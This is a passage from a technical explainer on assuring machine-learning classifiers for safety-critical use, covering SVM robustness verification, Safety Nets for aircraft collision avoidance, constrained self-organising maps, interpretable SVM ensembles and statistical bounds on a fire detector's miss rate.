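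In general, a linear SVM is robust if the size of the score exceeds δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This condition is harder to meet with more features, because small errors in each feature add up. With 20 equally weighted features and the same distance of 2 from the boundary, the tolerance for each feature falls from 1.43 to 0.45. Learning theory uses the margin to limit average error, but the guarantee here applies to individual readings and depends on each reading's distance from the boundary. A reading close to the boundary can therefore tolerate only small errors, however wide the margin was in training.

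This check is exact, so if it fails, the developer can construct a reading that changes the decision. To do this, the developer sets each feature to the end of its range that most favors a different decision, and can then ask whether such a reading could occur in practice.

The ranges can also differ between features. To test for a dead smoke sensor, the developer holds t at 5 and lets s vary from 0 to 10. At s = 0 the score is −2, so the detector misses the fire. The developer therefore learns, without lighting a test fire, that the detector fails Kurd and Kelly's criterion of tolerance to faulty inputs at this reading.

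A similar argument works for a self-organising map. If the nearest "fire" prototype is 3 units from a reading and the nearest "no fire" prototype is 7 units away, any change to the reading shorter than 2 units leaves that "fire" prototype less than 5 units away and every "no fire" prototype more than 5 units away, so the decision cannot change.

### Why kernels make it harder

In a linear SVM, the contributions of all the support vectors add up to one weight per feature, so more smoke always pushes the score in the same direction. They do not combine this way with a nonlinear kernel. The Gaussian kernel, for example, measures similarity to each support vector as e^(−a·d²), where d is the distance and a controls how fast similarity fades. As smoke increases, a reading may first move closer to a recorded fire and then away from it, towards a recording of steam. The lowest score can therefore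 lie anywhere in the box, so checking the corners is not enough. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) describes finding the exact minimum as generally NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

One shortcut uses the fact that the boundary is flat in the kernel's own space. If the developer knows how far an input change can move the reading in that space, she can compare that distance with the distance to the boundary, as before. With the Gaussian kernel, an input change of length d moves the reading by √(2 − 2e^(−a·d²)). *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (2023) derives bounds of this type for several common kernels and uses them to train SVMs that tolerate noisy data. The shortcut is a valid proof method but a conservative one, because it allows for movement in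 every direction of a vast space, while real readings can move in only a few.

### Ranzato and Zanella's verifier

Ranzato and Zanella's program, SAVer, uses a technique called abstract interpretation to calculate a range that is certain to contain every score in the box, rather than searching for the lowest score. If the whole range is positive, the decision cannot change.

The simplest version replaces each feature with an interval and does the SVM's arithmetic on intervals. But interval arithmetic does not track when two intervals represent the same number. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is zero, but subtracting the interval from itself gives −2 to 2. In a kernel SVM, each feature appears once for every support vector, so the error builds up.

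Ranzato and Zanella illustrate this with a small SVM that has two features, four support vectors and a degree-2 polynomial kernel. The input is (5, 1), and each feature may change by up to 1. Interval arithmetic gives a score between −9.23 and 12.74, which includes both signs and so doesn't show whether the classification can change. The calculation in effect lets the first feature be 6 when comparing the input with one support vector and 4 when comparing it with another, although the feature can have only one value at a time.

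Affine forms keep track of such connections. They write the features as 5 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ can be anything from −1 to 1, and carry these symbols through the calculation. The second support vector then contributes about −3.5ε₁ to the score and the fourth about +3.0ε₁, which mostly cancel. Squaring produces terms that do not fit this form, so SAVer replaces them with a safe allowance and collects all the allowances in a single extra symbol, ε_r. Without that economy, every support vector would add a symbol of its own. The final score is:

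1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753ε_r

Its lowest possible value is 0.20, so the SVM is robust at this reading. Affine forms do not always give the narrower range, so SAVer computes both ranges and keeps their overlap.

A "yes" from SAVer is sound, because the calculated range always contains the true one. SAVer returns "don't know" if the calculated range includes zero. This can happen because the classifier really does change its decision somewhere in the box, or because the approximation is too loose, as it was with intervals in the example. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that no general program checker can be fully automatic and also decide every case correctly. They treat soundness as the one requirement that a formal method must always meet.

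For a linear SVM with two classes, intervals alone are exact because each feature appears only once. With more classes, they are no longer exact. SAVer's ten-class SVMs combine 45 two-class SVMs by voting, and knowing exactly how each vote can vary does not show which votes can occur together. The fire detector has only two classes, so it avoids this problem.

A proof about a classifier may also fail to hold on the device that runs it. Proofs about exact real numbers can fail for a computer's rounded arithmetic. If the fire detector runs on a cheaper chip with less precise arithmetic, a score that the developer proved to be barely positive could come out negative. To account for rounding, SAVer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Urban and Miné note that, under the aviation software standard, a check on source code counts for the compiled program only if the compilation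 is also certified.

### What the tests showed

Ranzato and Zanella tested SVMs with linear kernels, Gaussian kernels, and polynomial kernels of degrees 2, 3 and 9. They used MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection showing clothes. Each picture has 784 pixels, and each collection has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. They left out test pictures that the SVM misclassified. On MNIST, these made up 3% of the test pictures for the Gaussian and polynomial kernels and 7% for the linear one.

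Ranzato and Zanella also compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a similar verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 MNIST test images. The percentages below are the shares of images for which each verifier proved the classifier robust. Ranzato and Zanella read the neural-network figures off charts in another paper.

| Largest change per pixel | SVM, Gaussian kernel | SVM, degree-9 polynomial | Network trained to resist attacks | Network with standard training |
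|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the brightness range | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 2% | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 3% | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The SVMs score very well in the table, but the scores depend on both the classifier and the verifier. The standard network may have scored 10% because it is fragile, or because DeepPoly's approximations were too loose to prove more. Each proof also covers only one picture and the inputs close to it. If the 100 pictures were a random sample, proving all of them robust would show with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of such pictures are robust.

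Another experiment let the pixels in a frame around the picture take any value, which resembles a group of failed sensors. SAVer proved far fewer Fashion-MNIST pictures robust than MNIST ones, because clothes often reach the edge of the picture and digits do not. It also proved a smaller share of pictures robust when the SVM had been trained on more pictures. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, though larger training sets also usually produce more support vectors, each of which adds some approximation error.

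Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for the fire detector, which has 20 features. On pictures with 784 features, intervals took a few milliseconds per picture and affine forms took at most half a second.

### Later work on SVMs and neural networks

Liu and colleagues noticed that SAVer loses precision on nonlinear kernels and treated the problem as optimisation. They rewrote the SVM as a small neural network. With a Gaussian kernel, one layer squares the differences between the reading and each support vector, and the next applies the exponential. Finding the lowest score then means choosing values for every layer, subject to equations that tie each layer to the one before.

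Those equations make the problem hard, so the Lagrangian dual method drops them as constraints and instead adds a weighted term to the score for each violation. These terms are zero for any solution that satisfies the equations, so the minimum of the new problem can never be higher than the true lowest score, whatever the weights. The program adjusts the weights to raise this lower limit and stops as soon as it is positive, which proves robustness. If it stays negative, the result is inconclusive, as with SAVer.

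Liu and colleagues tried the method on four pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. Compared with SAVer, it proved the same share of pictures robust with linear kernels, the same or slightly more with polynomial kernels, and clearly more with Gaussian kernels. It handles only two classes and is no faster. It looks like the better choice for a fire detector with a Gaussian kernel, although the tests used only the first 100 pictures of each test set.

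Neural networks have received much more attention than SVMs. Their verifiers compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which uses standard file formats for networks and for the properties to be proved. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of the 2026 contest as an objective comparison of how fast the tools run and how large a problem they can handle. SVM developers have nothing comparable, but Liu and colleagues' rewriting suggests that they could use a network verifier if it supports squares and exponentials.

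Large neural networks remain difficult to verify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reluplex, a 2017 tool, proved ten properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but that its computing time grows exponentially with network size. The paper also cites a 2023 comparison of tools on the same kind of problem, in which no tool both settled every case and handled large networks. A network with 20 inputs for the fire detector would be small by these standards.

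### A wrong decision can be robust

Local robustness requires a classifier to give the same output when its input changes slightly, but it does not require that output to be correct. A detector that always reports "no fire" is therefore locally robust at every reading, even though it misses every fire.

Ranzato and Zanella measured a milder version of this. They ran SAVer on the pictures that their SVM had misclassified to find cases where the SVM gave the same wrong answer throughout the box. They found some, but a much smaller share than among the correctly classified pictures, so the SVM's mistakes tended to be less stable than its correct decisions. For the fire detector, such a proof at a missed smouldering cable would mean that small variations in the readings would never set off the alarm.

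Robustness can conflict with correctness. If a smouldering cable and a steam leak produce readings within δ of each other, a classifier that labels both correctly is not robust at either reading.

When the detector catches a test fire, a proof extends that result to every reading in the box, but each box is tiny. If each of 20 features may vary by 5% of its range in either direction, one box fills 10⁻²⁰ of the input space, and the boxes for 3,000 test fires fill at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it. Real fires occupy only a small part of that space, so the boxes probably contain a larger share of future fires, but the proofs give no way to calculate that share and so cannot replace a measured miss rate.

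To prove that a decision is correct, the developer needs a source for the right answer other than the classifier. For parts of the input space, rules such as "alarm whenever all the temperature sensors read above 200 °C" provide it. She can define a box that contains every such reading, with any values for the other features, and have the verifier check whether the score is always positive there. In the two-feature example, any temperature above 8.4 contributes more than 5 to the score, so the alarm sounds whatever the smoke sensor reads. This proof establishes that the decision is correct throughout the region, as long as engineers agree with the rule.

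### Safety Nets

Aircraft collision avoidance is unusual because it has a complete set of right answers. ACAS X, the new family of systems, tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the advice in advance for a grid of possible encounters. The resulting table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while the latest flight computers that Christensen and colleagues cite have 512 megabytes. A neural network can store nearly the same information in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

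A Safety Net corrects the network's advice at grid points where it differs from the reference table. After training the network, the developer compares the two at every grid point. Wherever they differ, the developer stores the point and the reference advice in a small lookup table. In flight, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination agrees with the reference table at every grid point even if the network is less accurate, though the lookup table must then be larger.

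Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the complete Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The vertical networks alone were wrong at about 810,000 of 36.5 million points, so the stored corrections are essential.

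The networks trained on every grid point. Holding none back would normally be a serious mistake, but here the developers want the networks to memorise a table they already have. Christensen and colleagues therefore claim a generalisation gap of exactly zero, and offer this instead of the statistical bounds that the European aviation regulator asks for. The claim is correct on the grid, because the grid contains no unseen cases.

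The guarantee is weaker between grid points because the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point. At long range the points are up to 8,000 feet apart, and an aircraft 43,000 feet away is treated as if it were 40,000 feet away. The original system interpolates between neighbouring table entries, so the two may give different advice. An earlier Safety Net by Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) divided a smaller input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each one. They ran DeepPoly first, tried slower exact solvers on the boxes it left undecided, and stored the reference answers for those that still lacked a proof. Their guarantee covers whole regions, though only for fixed aircraft speeds and one moment in the encounter. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to whole regions for future work.

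Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is correct. If the table's designers misjudged how pilots respond, the Safety Net reproduces their error.

The method depends on having few inputs. Even for collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network. The horizontal system takes 20 microseconds per reading on an ordinary processor. At that speed, checking even a coarse grid of 10²⁰ readings for the fire detector would take about 63 million years. An MNIST-sized image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, even if each pixel can only be black or white.

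The other problem is the lack of a reference, which a faster computer would not solve. Nobody has a table that gives the right label for every possible picture, and most of the 10²³⁶ pictures are random speckle with no right label. The fire detector has reference answers only for its recordings and for the few rules that engineers can write down. A developer could reduce the detector to three features and use a physical simulation of fires to fill in a complete table. The detector would then match the simulation exactly on the grid, but she would still have to find out how well the simulation matches real fires.

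## Classifiers designed to be inspected and constrained

Developers can use proofs to check a classifier only against rules that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to choose a type of classifier that engineers can read. They can then compare what it has learned with what they know about fires, and correct or limit it where the two disagree. A self-organising map suits this approach because its prototypes are in the same units as the sensor readings. An SVM with only two features also suits it because an engineer can see the whole boundary on a plot.

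### How a self-organising map learns

Teuvo Kohonen published the algorithm in 1982. It repeats three steps:

1. Take a recording x and find the nearest prototype, c.
2. Move every prototype w_i towards the recording by the rule w_i ← w_i + η·h(i, c)·(x − w_i). The step size η is a number between 0 and 1. The neighbourhood factor h(i, c) is 1 for the nearest prototype and smaller for prototypes further from it on the grid.
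3. Reduce η and narrow the neighbourhood a little, then take another recording.

Suppose a map has four prototypes in a row, A to D, and two features, temperature and smoke density, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The step size is 0.5, and h is 1 for the nearest prototype, 0.5 for its immediate neighbours and 0 for the rest. The next recording is (5, 4):

| Prototype | Before | Distance from (5, 4) | Fraction of the gap it moves | After |
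|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4.24 | 0.25 | (2.75, 1.75) |
| B | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.5 | (4.5, 3.5) |
| C | (7, 6) | 2.83 | 0.25 | (6.5, 5.5) |
| D | (9, 9) | 6.40 | 0 | (9, 9) |

B is nearest to the recording, so it moves halfway towards it. A and C move a quarter of the way because they are next to B in the row, however far they are from the recording. Early in training, the neighbourhood covers much of the grid, so the whole map spreads across the data. By the end, each recording mainly moves its nearest prototype.

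### Does training settle?

Training a self-organizing map (SOM) usually settles in practice, but the proofs cover only restricted cases. They are strongest for a row of prototypes with a single feature. Such a row is ordered if its values rise, or fall, all the way along it, and no later update can undo that order. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (2007) cites work by Benaïm, Fort and Pagès on "almost sure" convergence in this case, meaning that training settles with probability 1.

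*Kohonen neural networks and genetic classification* (2008) reports that the main convergence results cover only one-dimensional maps and require conditions on how the step size changes. It adds that Kohonen stated his first theorem as almost sure convergence but proved only the weaker convergence in the mean. Nobody had yet proved a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence in more than one dimension. With genetic data, training could get stuck at unordered arrangements, and the results converged only after averaging over different sequences of training examples. The proven cases are far from covering a fire detector with 20 features.

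The theory would be easier if the map had an energy function, a single quantity that the training steps reduce on average. Standard theorems would then show that training reaches a low point of that function. The obvious candidate is the distortion, which for each recording adds up the squared distances to all the prototypes, each multiplied by its neighbourhood factor.

The distortion can jump when a recording's nearest prototype changes, and the update rule does not account for this. For example, suppose three prototypes in a row have a single feature, with values 0, 2 and 5, and a recording lies at 1, halfway between the first two. If the prototype at 0 counts as nearest, the recording contributes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to the distortion. If the prototype at 2 counts as nearest, the one at 5 becomes an immediate neighbour, and the contribution is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 16 = 9.5. A tiny movement across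 the midpoint therefore changes the contribution about sixfold.

With a fixed set of recordings, each step descends the distortion as long as no recording changes its nearest prototype. With continuous data, some recordings always lie on the borders between prototypes. *Concerning the differentiability of the energy function in vector quantization algorithms* credits several researchers, including Tolat in 1990 and Erwin and colleagues in 1992, with showing that in this case the rule does not descend any global energy function. Claussen, in *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps*, contrasts the rule with two related methods that do descend one, the Elastic Net and Linsker's algorithm.

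Using a fixed set of recordings does not fully solve the problem either. *Self Organizing Map algorithm and distortion measure* (2008) shows that the arrangements where training settles do not generally minimise the theoretical distortion, and gives an example in which the minimum always lies exactly on one of the jumps.

The missing theorems probably shouldn't worry the plant owner much if the developer freezes the map before installation. She can examine the finished prototypes regardless of how training produced them, and she can train the map several times from different starting points to see whether the results agree. The missing theorems matter far more for a map that keeps learning in service, as the self-organising network that NASA flew on an F-15 did, because nobody can predict where its prototypes will go.

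### What an engineer can read from a map

A fire detector with a 10 × 10 map has 100 prototypes of 20 values each, and an engineer can read all 2,000 numbers in a few days. One prototype might have a normal temperature, little smoke, and a high and rising level of carbon monoxide. The engineer would recognise a smouldering fire and expect the label "fire". If the label is "no fire", she has found a fault without running a fire test.

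The recordings assigned to each prototype are just as informative. Suppose one prototype is nearest to 12 steam leaks and 9 smouldering cables. By majority its label is "no fire", so the detector would miss cable fires like those nine. The engineer can see which readings the map wrongly groups together and ask for a sensor that would separate them. Some prototypes may have no recordings because their neighbours on two sides pulled them into a gap between groups of data. Their values do not describe any recorded event, and their labels need a separate decision.

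A prototype shows the middle of a region but not its edges. The border between two prototypes with different labels lies halfway between them in 20 dimensions, and it is hard to judge which side a reading falls on from two lists of 20 numbers.

The quantisation error, the average distance between an input and its nearest prototype, summarises how closely the map follows the data. It is easy to misread in several ways:

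- The average hides rare events. If 3,000 recordings lie 0.1 from their nearest prototype and 3 recordings of a battery fire lie 5 away, the quantisation error is still only 0.105.
- It depends on the units. If temperature runs from 0 to 200 and smoke density from 0 to 1, the map will follow temperature closely and almost ignore smoke, so developers normally rescale the features beforehand.
- More prototypes always allow a lower value. A map with one prototype for every recording can reach zero, but it is then just a lookup table.

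It also contains no information about labels. A smouldering cable whose readings almost match those of a steam leak is close to a prototype, and the detector still misses it.

### Turning prototypes into rules with limits

Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, wanted a network whose internal workings engineers could analyse and that could still learn after certification. They started from an existing design, the fuzzy self-organising map, which uses rules instead of prototypes. A prototype at (7, 6) becomes "if the temperature is about 7 and the smoke density is about 6, then the output is 8". "About" stands for a fuzzy set, which gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For "about 7", the degree might be 1 at 7 and fall steadily to 0 at 5 and 9. The network's output is an average of the rules' outputs, weighted by how well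 the reading matches each rule.

Engineers can therefore describe the same network in words or numbers and discuss each rule as a statement about the plant. Kurd and Kelly call their version with safety limits the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). They designed it to approximate a continuous function, such as valve position as a function of pressure, rather than to assign classes. The same design also suits a fire score that is compared with a threshold.

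Suppose such a score depends only on smoke density s and comes from three rules. "Low" applies fully at s = 0 and gives a score of 0, "medium" applies fully at 5 and gives 4, and "high" applies fully at 10 and gives 10. Between these points, the degrees of membership change linearly and add up to 1. At s = 6, "medium" applies to degree 0.8 and "high" to degree 0.2, so the score is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

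If the network goes on learning, the scores will drift. The engineers ask what could go wrong and set limits to prevent it. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, name omission, commission and discontinuous output among the failures that an adaptive controller's design has to deal with. Omission is a missing output, and commission is an output that should not occur. In the smoke example, these limits would work:

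| Failure | How learning could cause it | Limit that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The sets shrink until no rule applies at s = 7 | Neighbouring sets must always overlap |
| Commission | "Low" drifts upwards until clean air sets off the alarm | The score for "low" stays between 0 and 2 |
| Output outside the safe range | The score for "high" drifts down to 3 | "Medium" stays between 3 and 5, and "high" between 8 and 10 |
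| Discontinuous output | Two rules with very different scores end up side by side | The rules' centres stay 5 apart, so the score changes by at most 1.4 per unit of smoke |

The engineers can now calculate the lowest and highest scores the network could give, whatever it learns. At s = 6, the lowest possible score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0 and the highest is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.0. If the alarm sounds at a score of 3.5, it will always sound when s is at least 5.5 and never when s is below 2.5. Between those values, whether it sounds depends on what the network has learned. If training on new data would raise the "medium" score to 5.4, the limit holds it at 5.

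Such limits help to meet the criterion of predictable and repeatable behaviour. The network can still change any answer that the engineers have not protected, within these limits.

The limits come from hazard analysis, which Kurd and Kelly build into development from the start. Experts first write down the rules they know, even if the set is incomplete, and look for ways each rule could cause a hazard. They then insert the corrected rules into the network and train it on data, which may change rules or add new ones. Between rounds of training, the engineers extract the rules, check them, and either correct them by hand or prepare more data for the parts that look wrong. Before the network goes into service, a final analysis determines how far each value may safely move. Learning in service may adjust the values only within those limits and may not add rules.

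### A simulated gas turbine

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, took the design through this process for a jet engine. An engine wears between overhauls, so its original settings gradually become less suitable. A controller that adapts can compensate, and they expected it to save money compared with conventional control. Their results come from an engine model in their own simulation tool, so they show that the method can produce a working controller and a safety argument, but not how either would fare on a real engine.

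Kurd and colleagues later described serious problems with their design, one of which arises in emergencies. Jet engine controllers normally keep a safety margin of 6.6% from surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine, and hold the turbine blades at around 813 °C. But a pilot about to hit another aircraft needs all the thrust available, and a margin of 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730 °C may then be safer. Limits that the engineers fixed before the flight can therefore suddenly become wrong, even though the network always stays within them.

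Another problem, reported by Kurd and colleagues, is that limits of this kind are impractical for engineers to determine for controllers with several inputs. If each of the fire detector's 20 features had five fuzzy sets and every combination needed a rule, there would be about 95 trillion rules. A few hundred rules could be learned from the data instead, but engineers would then have to work out how they overlap in 20 dimensions, which is much harder than it was for smoke alone. An engine's adaptive controllers for the fuel flow, the inlet vanes and the nozzle also affect one another, so engineers cannot set the limits for one without considering the others.

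They propose revising the limits in flight. Software would rank the current risks, search for new controller settings and try each candidate on a detailed simulation of the engine before using it. They use a Rolls-Royce engine model that can imitate wear and actuator faults to illustrate how the software would accept or reject candidates, and they say that much work remains. The safety argument would then depend heavily on the simulation, which has to be accurate in the rare conditions for which engineers have the least data.

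### SVMs where there are no data

In *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (2008), Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann of Siemens plot an SVM that classifies its training data acceptably but changes its decision arbitrarily in a region with no data.

For example, suppose a developer trains an SVM on three temperature readings, normal running at 1 and 3 and a fire at 5, using the Gaussian kernel e^(−a·d²) with a = 1, where d is the difference between two readings. Training gives the fire reading a weight of 1.34, the two normal readings weights of 0.66 and 0.68, and the score an offset of −0.33. The detector labels all three readings correctly. At 6, the score is 0.16, so the detector reports a fire. At 7, the score is −0.30, so it reports no fire, although 7 is hotter than the fire reading in the training data.

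This happens because the kernel measures only similarity. A reading of 7 is not much like the recorded fire and even less like normal running, so all three contributions shrink and the offset determines the classification. Nothing in the training made the SVM treat hotter readings as more dangerous. Testing on held-out recordings will not reveal the fault if they cover the same temperature range as the training data.

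With one or two features, an engineer would notice a classifier's incorrect behavior on a plot. In *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*, Nusser, Otte and colleagues consider that infeasible with many features, where vast regions of the input space contain no data. Their motivating example is the system that fires a car's airbags and tightens its seat belts. It must respond to a frontal crash within 15 to 30 milliseconds, and it cannot reverse a wrong decision because an airbag works only once. They therefore want evidence that the classifier behaves correctly over the complete input space, including regions without crash data.

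### Ensembles of two-feature SVMs

The solution that Nusser and colleagues propose is to use several small SVMs, each of which sees only two or three features. The developer chooses a "preferred" class that no small SVM may misclassify. For the fire detector that would naturally be "fire", and training would go as follows:

1. Try every pair of features. With 20 features there are 190 pairs.
2. For each pair, train an SVM that calls no training fire "no fire", and keep the one that clears the most harmless recordings.
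3. Set aside the harmless recordings that it has cleared.
4. Train another small SVM on what remains, and continue until no further improvement is possible.

The finished detector reports "no fire" if any of the small SVMs does, and "fire" otherwise. An engineer can look at each SVM on a two-dimensional plot and reject one whose boundary bends oddly where there are no data.

The SVMs never misclassify a fire in the training recordings, but a new fire can still fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Each extra SVM adds another chance of missing it. If five SVMs each miss 1 new fire in 5,000, and they miss different ones, the detector misses 1 in 1,000. The detector therefore still needs to be tested on new recordings of the class that must not be misclassified.

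Nusser and colleagues demonstrate the method on an artificial data set called Cubes, which has three features. Class 0 has 100 points scattered around the origin. Class 1 has three groups of 50 points, each displaced from the origin along a different axis. They begin with Class 0 as the preferred class and penalize an error on it ten times as heavily as an error on Class 1.

The best first SVM uses features 1 and 2 and misses 53 of the 150 Class 1 points. About that many misses are expected, because the 50 points displaced along the third axis overlap Class 0 in those two features. Adding a second SVM, which uses features 2 and 3, reduces the misses to 4, and the ensemble still classifies every Class 0 point correctly.

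For the fire detector, this protects the wrong class. Class 0 resembles normal running, and the three Class 1 groups resemble three kinds of fire, each of which raises a different sensor reading. Missing 4 out of 150 fires in the training data is a rate of 2.7%, about 27 times the owner's limit. The owner would want Class 1 to be the protected class, but the method then fails because, whichever two features the developer picks, one kind of fire is hidden among the normal readings. An SVM that must not miss a fire can therefore classify hardly any readings as normal.

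To get round this, Nusser and colleagues build extra features with a small neural network. Each hidden unit adds only two of the original features, using learned weights, and applies a smooth function to the sum. They add the feature that combines features 2 and 3. A single SVM using feature 1 and this new feature then classifies every Class 1 point correctly and misclassifies 4 of the 100 Class 0 points. For the fire detector, this corresponds to no missed fires and 4 false alarms on the training data.

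That result is much better for safety, but the plot is harder to read. For example, one axis is still temperature, but the other is a nonlinear combination of smoke and carbon monoxide that no instrument displays. The engineer has to inspect a second plot to understand that combination before she can interpret the first.

Nusser and colleagues, who developed the approach, say that the version without the extra features has been successful in a safety-related application in automotive electronics. Their 2008 paper gives no failure rates or field figures to support this.

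### Inspectors miss things

All of this relies on somebody noticing what is wrong, and a readable classifier can still mislead its reader. For example, any of the small SVMs can cancel the alarm, so a temperature plot that shows "fire" for every high temperature does not prove that the detector will sound. A burning pool of alcohol gives off a lot of heat but very little smoke, and an SVM that uses only smoke and humidity may well output "no fire". To rule this out, an engineer has to check that every "no fire" region on every plot is safe whatever the values of the other 18 features.

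Protecting "no fire" instead makes this part of the inspection simpler. Any SVM can then raise the alarm by itself, so the temperature plot alone shows that every very hot reading triggers it. But this arrangement is also the less sensitive one, and it missed 4 fires out of 150.

An inspector also judges a classifier against her own idea of the right answer. If she has not thought of battery fires either, she will not notice that the map has no prototype for them. Inspection and testing can therefore miss the same gap, and a safety case that counts them as independent checks overstates the assurance they provide.

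A developer could measure how well inspectors detect faults by planting some in copies of the classifier, for instance by reversing a label or moving a boundary, and giving the copies to engineers who do not know where the faults are. If the engineers find 30 out of 30 planted faults, there is 95% confidence that they would find at least 90% of faults of the same kind. Their detection rate for other faults may be lower, since the faults a developer thinks of planting are probably easier to find than those she would never have imagined. Even so, a measured detection rate is better evidence than a signed review form.

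### The price in accuracy

Nusser and colleagues call it obvious that complex models perform better on the available data, and describe their own method as a trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. Kurd and Kelly had raised a similar concern, that constraints can restrict a network so much that it loses the advantages that made it worth using.

For the fire detector, the owner's limit partly settles the choice between a readable classifier and an opaque one. If the readable one misses 1 fire in 500 and the opaque one misses 1 in 2,000, the readable one fails the requirement. Seeing why it fails does not help the people in the building, though it may help the developer build a better classifier.

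But higher accuracy on the available data may not carry over to the plant. Suppose that technicians always open the chamber door just before they light a fire, so that humidity drops in every fire recording. An opaque classifier can exploit this drop and score better on test recordings from the same chamber, but it loses that advantage in the plant, where no door opens. If the classifier is readable, an engineer can find "humidity falls" among the conditions for "fire", question it and remove it. This lowers the classifier's accuracy in the chamber but stops it from relying on a cue that is absent in the plant.

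How much a constraint reduces accuracy also depends on how the developer imposes it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) leaves the main network opaque and adds a final layer that enforces stated rules about the order of the classes. A rule might require that one piece of advice never rank first in a certain region of the inputs. If the network's scores break a rule, the added layer reorders them. It keeps the network's original first choice whenever the rules permit, so it lowers accuracy only where the rules conflict with the correct labels.

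The test case was a 45-network version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for unmanned aircraft. The added layer guarantees that each network's output obeys all the applicable rules. An alternative method, ART, adds a penalty during training that measures how far the network breaks the rules, and it can give a guarantee only if training reduces that penalty to zero.

For the fire detector, such a layer could enforce the rule "alarm whenever all the temperature sensors read above 200 °C" with almost no loss of accuracy, and it would have corrected the SVM that stopped reporting a fire at higher temperatures. It would not help with the smouldering cable, because nobody has a rule for that case.

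A developer can also combine a readable model with a more accurate one by letting the second adjust the first only slightly. If the three smoke rules give a score of 5.2 and the opaque model may change it by at most 0.5, the final score lies between 4.7 and 5.7. The engineers' guarantees would still hold, but over a slightly narrower range, with the alarm certain from s = 6 upwards instead of 5.5. The opaque model could change the outcome on borderline readings, where the readable model is most likely to be wrong.

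## Statistical tests on data kept back from training

Once the developer has settled on one detector, she can test it on fires that were not used to train or choose it, and count the misses. She can then calculate a limit on the miss rate from only the number of test fires and the number of misses. The calculation is the same for an SVM, a self-organising map, a neural network or a human watchman. A more flexible family of rules loosens the bounds calculated from training data, but it does not affect this limit because the test fires had no influence on the rule.

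### How many fires

A detector with a true miss rate of p catches n independent fires with probability (1 − p)^n. At the owner's limit, p = 0.001, that probability may be at most δ = 0.05:

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

The two logarithms are −2.9957 and −0.0010005, so the detector must catch 2,995 fires without a miss. A worse detector has an even smaller chance of doing so. For any small p, the number needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/p.

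The 95% confidence describes the test, not the detector. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of self-driving cars, distinguishes this confidence from the probability that a particular system is good enough. To calculate that probability, the developer needs to start with some belief about the detector from before the test.

A detector has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. One that misses 1 fire in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 2,995. The developer can improve its chances by planning a longer test that allows some misses:

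| Misses allowed | Fires needed | Chance that a detector missing 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

She has to choose the row before the test. Suppose she plans for no misses, sees one, and continues to 4,740 fires, hoping for no more misses. A detector at the owner's limit can then pass in two ways, so its total chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

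For any other result, she can use the exact binomial interval that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. After k misses in n fires, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n − i) = δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n fires the detector misses. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ. For a two-sided 95% interval, she replaces δ with 0.025 and sets the lower limit to the value of p at which k or more misses would have probability 0.025.

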